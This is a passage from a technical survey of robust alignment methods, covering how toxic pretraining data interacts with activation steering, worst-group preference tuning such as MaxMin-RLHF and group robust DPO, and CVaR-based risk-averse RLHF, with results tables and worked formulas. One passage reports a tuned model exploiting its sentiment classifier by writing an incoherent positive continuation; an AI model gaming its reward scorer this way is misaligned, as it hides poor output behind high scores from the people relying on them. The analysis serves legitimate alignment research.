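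DoReMi's mixture may make a model more toxic, because it replaced medical papers, patents and court opinions with general web pages, which probably contain more insults and slurs per million words. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) provides a way to test this. It compared versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 after further pretraining on either toxic or non-toxic documents, sampling 25 continuations from each version for each of 100,000 prompts and scoring their toxicity. Running the same test on two models that differ only in their domain weights would show how the reweighting affects toxicity.

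In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the share of toxic text directly. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in five-point steps while keeping the amount of C4 constant, so adding toxic text did not reduce the amount of clean text. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

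Without intervention, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan in their training data increased. The researchers then identified the parts of the network whose activity best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and shifted that activity in the harmless direction while the model wrote. With this steering, models that had seen a moderate amount of 4chan were less toxic than models that had seen none, but toxicity rose again beyond a certain share.

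Li and colleagues explain this by how the network represents toxicity. In a toy model that had to store more features than it had dimensions, features overlapped less with others as they became more common in the training data. A language model that has seen hardly any toxic text may likewise mix up its representation of toxicity with unrelated concepts, so that suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan data than from that of the model trained without any.

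The study covers one small model size and one extreme source of toxic text, and its main intervention steers generation without changing the model's parameters. It provides little evidence about text that is dangerous because of the information in it, such as instructions for making a weapon, where better knowledge of the subject is itself the problem. For ordinary toxic text, it does show that a pretraining mixture can raise or lower a model's toxicity depending on what developers do afterwards. If DoReMi's heavier weighting of web pages brings in more abuse, the base model may become more toxic and the steered model less toxic. Past the turning point, both may become more toxic.

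## Preference tuning for the group served worst

The groups in pretraining are sources of text, and learning from one source often helps with another. In preference tuning, the groups can be people who want different answers to the same prompt, so a gain for one group may be a loss for another. Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's choices, which averages out their disagreements before tuning starts.

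Preference tuning usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose that 80% of annotators like detailed answers and 20% like brief ones, and that everyone picks their favorite kind 90% of the time. In the pooled data, the detailed answer wins $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of comparisons, so its fitted reward is higher by $\log(0.74/0.26)\approx1.05$. The majority's choices alone would give a gap of 2.20, and the minority's a gap of −2.20. Tuning then amplifies the pooled gap. If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives the detailed answer about 35,000 times as often as the brief one, even though a fifth of the annotators like brief answers.

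In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a pooled reward model predicts a minority's choices. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, using prompts that gave two groups of users different tastes. With equal numbers of users in each group, the reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, which is worse than chance for the minority. Overall accuracy can hide this failure. On test data with the same 10:1 mix, it would be 68.9%, almost the same as the 68.6% for equal groups.

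### Direct preference optimisation

Most of the methods below build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO tunes the policy on preference pairs without training a separate reward model. It starts from the best RLHF policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and solves for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

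where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,D)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

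The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin. At the start of tuning, the policy equals the reference policy, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2\approx0.693$. If tuning doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

DPO is simpler than RLHF because the policy doesn't have to generate new responses during training. But its loss is still an average over pairs, so with the 80/20 annotators above, it leads to the same lopsided policy as the pooled reward model.

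### Group robust preference optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,D_g),$$

where $D_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$. They also add the group's name or description to the prompt, so that the model can answer different groups differently. Many papers shorten the method's name to GRPO, which is also the abbreviation of group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

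The method applies group DRO to the DPO loss, alternating between updates to the group weights and the policy. Each step draws a group with probability $N_g/N$, its share of the data, and then one comparison from that group. As in DoReMi, the weights update exponentially. The algorithm multiplies the group's weight $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta N\ell/N_g)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the comparison and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the weights. It then updates the policy with the gradient for that comparison, multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for drawing small groups less often. For example, a group with a tenth of the data is drawn in about one step out of ten, so each draw counts ten times.

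Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group and average versions of the RLHF objective have the same ideal policy when the prompt identifies the group, as it does here. A policy that could set every probability freely would give the 80% their detailed answers and the 20% their brief ones. The groups compete only because they share the parameters of one network.

The researchers tested their method on real opinions using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on data from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected one was another option picked at random. They used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that replaces the logarithmic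 loss with a squared one. When each pair has only one recorded winner, DPO can keep lowering its loss by increasing the margin without limit, whereas IPO targets a finite margin.

Ramesh and colleagues show in graphs that, averaged over five runs, the worst-group version of IPO had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst country than ordinary IPO, and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries. During training, the weights shifted to two groups that the model had predicted poorly from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which had two of the three largest datasets, so a shortage of data does not explain the poor predictions.

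Experiments on artificial data with two groups separated the effects of group size and difficulty. The baseline was importance sampling, which weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, importance sampling did almost as well as the adversary. When one group's preferences were also harder to learn, the adversary did clearly better. In two of the additional settings, however, worst-group IPO overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst group than ordinary IPO did. Ramesh and colleagues say that the method offers no significant advantage if the groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

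They also propose a compromise for cases where the pure worst-group objective costs too much average performance:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)+\chi\max_g\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,D_g).$$

The designer fixes the weights $\mu_g$, for instance at equal values, and $\chi$ runs from 0 (average only) to 1 (worst group only). With five groups, equal $\mu_g$, and $\chi=0.5$, each group gets between 10% and 60% of the weight. The paper leaves open how to choose $\chi$.

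### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues keep the reward model but train one for each group, and then look for the policy that maximises the smallest group's average reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

"Smallest" refers to the reward, not the size of the group. At each step, the algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest average, and makes one reinforcement learning update to increase that group's reward.

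An expectation-maximisation algorithm can infer the groups from annotators' choices, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices taken together. It then refits each model to its annotators' choices and repeats both steps. If one reward model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, the products are 0.252 and 0.048, so the algorithm assigns the person to the first model.

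In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data rewarded positive film reviews and 20% rewarded short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The larger test used the open model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of simulated user groups. The clustering put every user in the right group after four rounds. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answer to the original model's. In the 10:1 row, group B is the minority.

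| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| One reward model, users 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| One reward model, users 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

The untuned model served all three minorities better than the 10:1 model did. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this problem, but its users were evenly split, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the worse-served group in each pair gained 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

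The two GPT-2 groups' preferences were compatible, since a review can be both positive and short. When preferences conflict, MaxMin-RLHF has to compromise, because its prompts don't identify the user's group. For example, a detailed answer might have a reward of +1.1 for the majority and −1.1 for the minority, with the rewards reversed for a brief answer. Ignoring the KL penalty, giving each answer half the time maximizes the worst-off group's average reward, which is then 0 for both groups. Always giving the detailed answer yields an average reward of 0.66 over an 80/20 population. If the model had access to the user's group, it could give every user the answer with a reward of +1.1.

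MaxMin-RLHF also depends on giving the groups' rewards a common zero point, because the Bradley–Terry model determines only differences in reward. Adding 5 to one group's reward for every response changes none of the model's predicted choices, but it could stop that group from ever having the lowest reward. Group robust preference optimization avoids this problem because its loss is based on the predicted probabilities of choices. *MPO* (2025) objects to MaxMin-RLHF on practical grounds, arguing that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. It proposes a way to combine policies tuned to different preferences that takes less compute.

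### Noise and shift without named groups

Other methods keep the pooled data and guard against errors in it, or against a difference between the annotators and the eventual users. Dr. DPO (Wu et al., 2025) is designed for flipped labels. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a study of question answering about financial regulation, says Dr. DPO aims to resist pairwise noise, such as a wrong choice between two responses, while keeping DPO's existing robustness to pointwise noise, such as poor responses. Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs whose label the policy already finds probable. In its simplest setting, a pair with a predicted probability of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. Worst-group training moves weight in the opposite direction. Dr. DPO's weighting is sensible if the labels are wrong, but a minority's sincere preferences can look just like flipped labels.

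*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead minimises the DPO loss under the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the one that produced the training data. It targets changes in the preferences themselves, for example when users care more about one quality of an answer than the annotators did. Its KLDPO variant measures distance by KL divergence, so the worst distribution can only reweight existing comparisons. Its WDPO variant uses the Wasserstein distance, which also allows slight changes to the comparisons, with larger changes using up more of $\rho$.

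*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) addresses the same kind of shift with DRO-REBEL, an extension of REBEL. In REBEL, the policy generates two responses, a reward model scores them, and a regression fits the change in the responses' relative log-probability to the difference in their rewards. DRO-REBEL performs this regression against a worst-case distribution. Sahu and Wells report that it beat both ordinary and robust baselines on preference mixtures not seen in training. They also prove that its squared parameter error shrinks as $d/n$ for $d$ parameters and $n$ examples, whereas earlier proofs for WDPO and KLDPO gave only $\sqrt{d/n}$. The faster rate comes from a better analysis that also applies to WDPO and KLDPO, so it is not an advantage of DRO-REBEL. The proof assumes linear rewards and training data that cover the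 relevant cases.

Distributionally robust token optimization is designed to handle changes in the wording, language or difficulty of prompts. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) splits each response into at most eight spans, cutting where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain, and lets an adversary put more weight on spans with a high loss. One version uses KL divergence to limit how far the adversary can shift the weights. The other uses a chi-squared distance, which in practice means adding a multiple of the standard deviation of the span losses to their mean.

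They tuned Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples and compared the result with the same token-level method without the adversary. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, was 18.0% without the adversary, 22.4% with the chi-squared version and 18.8% with the KL version. When the chi-squared version reweighted whole responses instead of spans, it reached only 18.6%. The span-level chi-squared version gained most on GSM8K, the benchmark closest to the training data, where accuracy rose from 73.2% to 78.7%. On a Spanish translation of those problems, the chi-squared version gained 0.8 points and the KL version gained 1.6. The improvement is therefore not specific to shifted prompts. Every figure comes from a single training run.

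### Worst-group and average accuracy compared

Jian and Yang (2026) compared several of these methods in *TPO*. They tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on preferences built from a dataset of emotional text, which they clustered into six groups. The table shows the percentage of preference pairs that each model ordered correctly after they changed the groups' proportions at test time. "Group weights only" is a version of their own method that reduces to group robust preference optimization as a special case.

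| Method | Qwen, average | Qwen, worst group | Llama, average | Llama, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.80 | 76.15 | 88.23 | 83.44 |
| Dr. DPO | 81.65 | 77.06 | 84.65 | 79.87 |
| WDPO | 82.72 | 78.90 | 87.24 | 80.86 |
| Group weights only | 82.96 | 76.76 | 88.61 | 83.39 |

Reweighting the groups did not lower the average score here, but it barely helped the worst group, which gained 0.6 points on Qwen and lost 0.05 on Llama. With unchanged proportions, Qwen lost 2 points on average and half a point on the worst group. The groups came from clustering the text, so they may not have had conflicting preferences, which would leave reweighting little to correct.

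WDPO was no more consistent on the shift it was designed for. When Jian and Yang changed the mixture of two reward functions that generated the preferences, WDPO's worst-group accuracy was 3.3 points higher than DPO's on Qwen and 1.7 points lower on Llama.

The full TPO method adds two more adversaries to the group weights. One slightly changes the numerical representation of the prompt, and the other flips up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels. The full method reached 81.65% on Qwen's worst group under the changed proportions. The prompt adversary alone reached 80.43%, so most of the gain over DPO did not require group weights.

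### Small groups and noisy groups

A worst-group objective requires someone to define the groups. *A-IPO* (2025) objects that a related method's performance depends heavily on dividing people correctly by their beliefs. One option is to cluster users, as in MaxMin-RLHF. But Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated users, each following one of two written descriptions, and gave the algorithm the number of groups. Real people differ in many ways at once, and a person who has made only two or three comparisons is hard to assign to a group.

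Each group must also have enough data. In Ramesh and colleagues' convergence proof, the bound on the remaining error after $T$ steps is proportional to $\sqrt{N/(N_{\min}T)}$, where $N$ is the size of the whole dataset and $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, so halving that group's share of the data doubles the number of steps needed for the same guarantee. More steps don't help if the group's few comparisons are unrepresentative. For TPO, Jian and Yang bound the error from unrepresentative data by a term that shrinks as $N_{\min}^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data from the smallest group.

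Noise in a group's labels can do more damage than the group's small size. Suppose that one group's members agree on 95% of comparisons and another's on only 60%, perhaps because careless annotators labelled the second group's data. Even a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.20 on the first group and 0.67 on the second. The worst-group loss therefore can't fall below 0.67, so the model's loss on the first group could rise to 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 of a coin toss, without increasing the objective. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels and a lower average utility among the general limitations of robust DPO.

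One remedy is to limit how far the adversary can shift the group weights. With two groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi=0.5$, Ramesh and colleagues' blended objective keeps at least a quarter of the weight on the cleaner group. Jian and Yang let the group weights move only a set distance from the training proportions. If that distance is 0.1, a group with 5% of the data can have at most 15% of the weight. Another remedy would be to subtract a baseline from the loss, as DoReMi does, but group robust preference optimization uses the raw loss.

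TPO's label adversary limits the damage from individual wrong labels. It changes the loss on a pair with margin $m$ to $-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\max(m,0)$, which for $\rho$ between 0 and ½ is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or 2.94 for $\rho=0.05$. Training therefore does not keep making the policy more confident in a label that may be wrong. Jian and Yang tested this by flipping some of the training labels. When they flipped pairs at random, a method designed for random flips did best. When they flipped the pairs with the clearest winners, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at higher rates.

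### Harm categories as groups

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the groups could be kinds of prompt, including harmful ones, but their experiments used countries and artificial data. Chakraborty and colleagues used groups with different tastes, and Jian and Yang used clusters of emotional text. None of these experiments used harm categories or vulnerable users as groups, so they don't show what would happen to the worst-served group of either kind. DRO-REBEL's tests include a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, but the method has no named groups. Jin and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

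*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) applied DPO to human ratings of toxicity and compared five ways of turning annotators' disagreements into preference pairs. The choice of method directly affects vulnerable people, because a majority vote discards the judgment of the few annotators who recognise a slur that the others miss. However, training still minimised the average DPO loss rather than the loss for the worst-served group.

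Harm categories would be easy to use as groups, but the DPO loss is poorly suited to finding the most dangerous category because it depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not on how often the policy produces harm. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful reply to 10% of prompts about self-harm and to 0.01% of prompts about weapons. If tuning halves the probability of the harmful reply and doubles that of the safe reply in each preference pair, the loss is 0.626 for both categories. The adversary would then treat them as equally bad, although harmful replies about self-harm remain a thousand times more common.

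Worst-group training also treats every group's preferences as legitimate. If one cluster of annotators consistently prefers abusive replies, a model that refuses to write them serves that cluster worst, and MaxMin-RLHF would push the model towards writing them. Developers would have to exclude such preferences before training, which requires a judgment about harm that the preference data don't contain.

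## Reinforcement learning on the worst outputs in a batch

DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so it can't penalise a harmful response missing from that set. In RLHF, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and the algorithm can rank each batch by score and learn only from the lowest-scoring ones, with the aim of raising the CVaR of the reward instead of its mean. Researchers first developed this technique for games and simulated driving, where they also found its two main weaknesses.

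### The CVaR policy gradient

RLHF usually improves a policy with a policy gradient. If the response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has the reward $R$, the algorithm changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the direction that makes the response more likely. Responses with a reward above the baseline $b$ therefore become more likely, and the rest less likely. Any constant can serve as $b$, because it changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average.

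Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the equivalent for CVaR. Earlier methods suited decisions that don't alter the odds. An investor chooses a portfolio, for example, but the choice rarely moves the market. Training a policy does alter the odds, because it changes which outputs occur. If $q_\alpha$ is the VaR, the reward at the edge of the worst $\alpha$-fraction, the gradient is

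$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-q_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\;\big|\;R\le q_\alpha\big].$$

The baseline here has to be the VaR, $q_\alpha$, which is the reward at the upper edge of the tail. Suppose an update moves a probability of 0.01 from a response with reward 1 to good responses. The tail must still contain a fraction $\alpha$ of all outcomes, so it expands to include another 0.01 at its edge. If the edge is at 4, outcomes with reward 4 replace outcomes with reward 1, a gain of 3 per unit of probability. The factor $R-q_\alpha=1-4=-3$ accounts for this replacement.

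To estimate the gradient from a batch of $B$ responses, the algorithm sorts the rewards, takes the $\lceil\alpha B\rceil$-th lowest as its estimate $\hat q_\alpha$, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le\hat q_\alpha\}\,(R_i-\hat q_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take ten responses, $\alpha=0.3$, and lowest rewards of 1, 2 and 4. The edge is at 4, so the three responses get factors of −3, −2 and 0, and the other seven get nothing. Without the baseline, the factors would be 1, 2 and 4, and training would make all three bad responses more likely. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from leaving out the baseline can be arbitrarily large and does not disappear with more samples. With the baseline, the estimate is still slightly biased, because $\hat q_\alpha$ is itself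 an estimate, but the bias shrinks as $1/\sqrt{B}$.

One test of the method used Tetris, with a scoring rule that gave 1 point for clearing one line and 16 for clearing four at once. This rule rewards letting the blocks pile up for a big clearance, which is risky. Training started from a partly trained player and used either the CVaR gradient at $\alpha=0.05$ or the ordinary gradient, with 1,000 games per update. The CVaR gradient produced a player with better results in its worst 5% of games but a lower average score. This player avoided building deep, narrow gaps, which can score well when a piece fills them but raise the height of the stack.

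### Wasted samples and blindness to success

At most $\alpha B$ of the $B$ samples contribute to an update. In the risk-averse literature, $\alpha$ is often between 0.01 and 0.05, so at most 4 to 20 episodes in a batch of 400 contribute, and the gradient estimate is noisy. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe a second problem, which they call blindness to success. An algorithm that trains only on the worst episodes discards the episodes in which the policy did something right.

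Their example is a maze in which an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, so the short route has the better average score. But in the worst 5% of trips along it, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the long route is better at $\alpha=0.05$. During training with the standard CVaR gradient, the agent took the long route in up to half the episodes of a batch. None of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them.

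In most updates, the agent wandered about in all of the worst episodes without meeting the guard or reaching the target, and each of these episodes had a return of −32. The edge of the tail was then also −32, so every factor $R_i-\hat q_\alpha$ was zero and the policy stopped changing. Greenberg and colleagues call a run of identical worst returns a tail barrier. If the worst $\beta$-fraction of returns are identical and $\beta>\alpha$, the probability that the algorithm learns from a better return within $n$ updates of $N$ episodes each is at most $n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$. With $N=400$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.25$, this bound is below one in ten million even after a million updates.

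Training a language model can run into the same barrier if the scorer returns only 0 for "unsafe" or 1 for "safe". Suppose 15% of responses are unsafe and $\alpha=0.1$. The worst tenth then consists entirely of zeros, the edge is at 0, and the gradient vanishes. If only 5% of responses are unsafe, the edge is at 1, each unsafe response has a factor of −1, and training works. A tail objective with a binary scorer therefore gives no useful signal until unsafe responses are rarer than $\alpha$. Including the KL penalty in the return breaks the ties, but it separates the tied responses by their drift from the reference policy rather than by harm. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists discarded samples and vanishing gradients as limitations of the method.

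### A gradual schedule and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to start with the ordinary average and increase risk aversion slowly. Their algorithm lowers the risk level linearly from 1 to the target $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training, then holds it there. Early updates therefore include successful episodes, and the returns vary enough to give a gradient.

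The second remedy changes which episodes the agent experiences. Bad outcomes come partly from the agent's choices and partly from the conditions it faces, such as an expensive guard. A sampler uses the cross-entropy method to make the conditions that lead to the lowest returns more common. In each round, it generates episodes, picks out those with the worst returns, and shifts its settings towards their conditions. To keep the objective the same, the algorithm divides an episode's weight by how much more often the sampler produces its conditions than the original distribution does, so conditions that appear five times as often count one-fifth as much. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, in case the agent's weak points change. If the sampler could draw exactly from the tail, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall by at least a factor of $1/\alpha$, which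 would make up for the samples that the standard method discards.

In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when training used both the sampler and the schedule. With only the sampler, it remained blind to the long route. With only the schedule, it saw the long route but learned the short one, because the early, nearly risk-neutral updates favored the route with the better average. Starting from a policy already improved by ordinary training did not help, because that policy also preferred the short route.

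The combination also worked in a driving simulation where the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. At $\alpha=0.01$, it reduced the average cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods. The standard CVaR gradient did worse on this measure than ordinary training, which doesn't target the tail. The sampler requires some control over the training conditions. In a simulator, this means adjusting a few numbers, such as how often the car in front brakes. For a language model, the conditions are the prompts, and all possible prompts are much harder to describe with a few settings.

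### Risk-averse RLHF

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025), presented at NeurIPS 2024, adapted the gradual schedule to RLHF but did not adopt the sampler. Its abstract names "rare but significant events" as a particular target.

Training begins with a model that supervised fine-tuning has already adapted to positive or non-toxic text, so that it produces some good responses from the start. Each iteration then has four steps:

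1. The algorithm draws $B$ prompts, and the policy writes one response to each.
2. A fixed scorer rates the responses, and the algorithm subtracts each response's share of the KL penalty to get its return.
3. It ranks the $B$ responses by return and keeps the $B_0$ lowest.
4. It updates the policy on those $B_0$ responses with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard policy-gradient method of RLHF.

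PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each point in a response. A token's advantage measures how much higher the return was after that token than the critic predicted. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. In risk-averse RLHF, the critic also learns only from the $B_0$ selected responses.

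The number $B_0$ shrinks during training. For the first $i_0$ iterations out of a total of $M$, the algorithm uses the full batch. After that,

$$B_0=\Big\lceil B\cdot\max\big(\alpha,\;1-K(i-i_0)\big)\Big\rceil,\qquad K=\frac{1-\alpha}{\lceil\rho M\rceil-i_0},$$

where $i$ is the current iteration and $\rho$ is the fraction of training after which $B_0$ reaches its minimum. Take $B=128$, $\alpha=0.2$, $M=100$, $i_0=30$ and $\rho=0.95$. Then $K=0.8/65\approx0.0123$. At iteration 60, the share is $1-30\times0.0123\approx0.631$, so the algorithm keeps the 81 lowest responses. From iteration 95 onwards, it keeps 26. Over the whole run, about 70% of the responses take part in an update, and only the last six iterations use the target risk level.

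Chaudhary and colleagues quote the sample estimate of the CVaR gradient, with the VaR as its baseline, but their algorithm runs ordinary PPO on the selected responses. The CVaR gradient never makes a selected response more likely, because it weights each one by a factor that is zero or negative. PPO compares tokens with the critic's predictions, and the implementation then shifts the advantages so that their mean is zero. Some tokens therefore become more likely even if all the selected responses are poor. This probably reduces blindness to success, since the policy can learn from the better replies to difficult prompts. But the method no longer follows the gradient for which Tamar and colleagues proved convergence, and is closer to ordinary RLHF with extra training on low-scoring cases.

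### Results on three generation tasks

The researchers turned three classification datasets into writing tasks:

- In IMDB-Gen, the model sees up to 64 tokens of a film review and adds up to 48 more, with the aim of making the sentiment positive. The scorer is a sentiment classifier.
- In Jigsaw-Gen, it continues a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page after up to 8 tokens and writes up to 32. The scorer is a toxicity classifier called toxic-bert, with the sign reversed so that higher scores mean less toxic text.
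- In RealToxicityPrompts-Gen, it sees up to 32 tokens of web text and writes another 32, with the same toxicity scorer.

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The researchers scored each test prompt on its own and grouped the difficult, low-scoring ones into a "tail". The cutoff was −2.5 or lower for IMDB-Gen and +5 or lower for the two toxicity tasks. The table gives the mean score of the completions for the tail prompts, with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets where reported.

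| Model | IMDB-Gen | Jigsaw-Gen | RealToxicityPrompts-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark (selective fine-tuning) | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| RLHF | −1.16 (0.37) | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.56 (0.08) |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 (0.51) | 2.06 (0.06) | 2.83 (0.05) |

Risk-averse RLHF had the highest score on all three tasks. Its largest gain over RLHF was 0.72 points on IMDB-Gen, but results also varied most between runs on that task, and the gain is only about twice its standard error. The gains on the toxicity tasks were smaller, at 0.36 and 0.27 points, but much larger relative to the variation between runs. Quark's figures come from existing models with 762 million parameters, so the comparison with Quark also reflects differences in model size and training.

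Chaudhary and colleagues repeated IMDB-Gen with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. On difficult prompts, risk-averse RLHF scored −1.11, compared with −1.51 for RLHF. This was a single run under tight memory limits, with a batch size of 8 and GPT-2 as the reference model, and a time limit stopped training after 70% of the data. If $\alpha$ was 0.4, as in the GPT-2 experiment, the last updates used only four responses each.

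The same classifiers supplied the rewards in training and the scores in testing, so a policy that learned to exploit a classifier's errors would also score higher in testing. One of the IMDB-Gen test prompts calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which scores well but contradicts the rest of the review. A high score on this task shows that training can change the model's tone after a negative opening, which is a useful test of the algorithm but does not show that the algorithm prevents harm.

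Perplexity on IMDB-Gen rose from 44.3 with RLHF to 47.4 with risk-averse RLHF. The researchers consider this increase marginal and take the result as evidence that the model's text is coherent. However, they measured perplexity on a fixed set of positive reviews from the dataset, so the figure measures how well the model predicts those reviews, not how readable its own writing is. The model's completions are more direct evidence. The risk-averse model wrote about as many tokens as the RLHF model or more, used a similar variety of phrases, and did not simply repeat words such as "great" to raise its score.

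### Average reward also rose

Risk-averse RLHF improved both the tail and the average, whereas in Tetris a better tail came with a lower average. On the full test set of RealToxicityPrompts-Gen, the average score was 4.58 with risk-averse RLHF and 4.29 with RLHF, and for GPT-J on IMDB-Gen it was 1.24 and 1.01 respectively. Each comparison comes from one run. The method needs no second model to score harm and no extra memory, and its only additional computation is ranking the responses. It is attractive if most of the harm comes from a recognisable class of difficult prompts, because it improves performance on them without lowering the average.

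Training on the average produces a lower average, which may seem odd. In theory, the mean and pooled-tail objectives don't conflict here. A policy that could set every probability freely would have the same optimum for both, as it does for the per-prompt tail. The pooled tail would consist of the prompts with the lowest regularised reward, and no other policy could do better on those prompts on average. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) makes the related point that methods mixing a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one work mainly where the best risk-neutral and risk-averse actions coincide.

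The difference must therefore come from the limits of real training. The policy may have little left to learn from easy prompts. It usually gives a harmless comment a harmless continuation, so an update on that comment changes little, while a hostile comment exposes the errors it still makes. The GPT-2 runs went through the training prompts only once, so the choice of examples for each update matters more.

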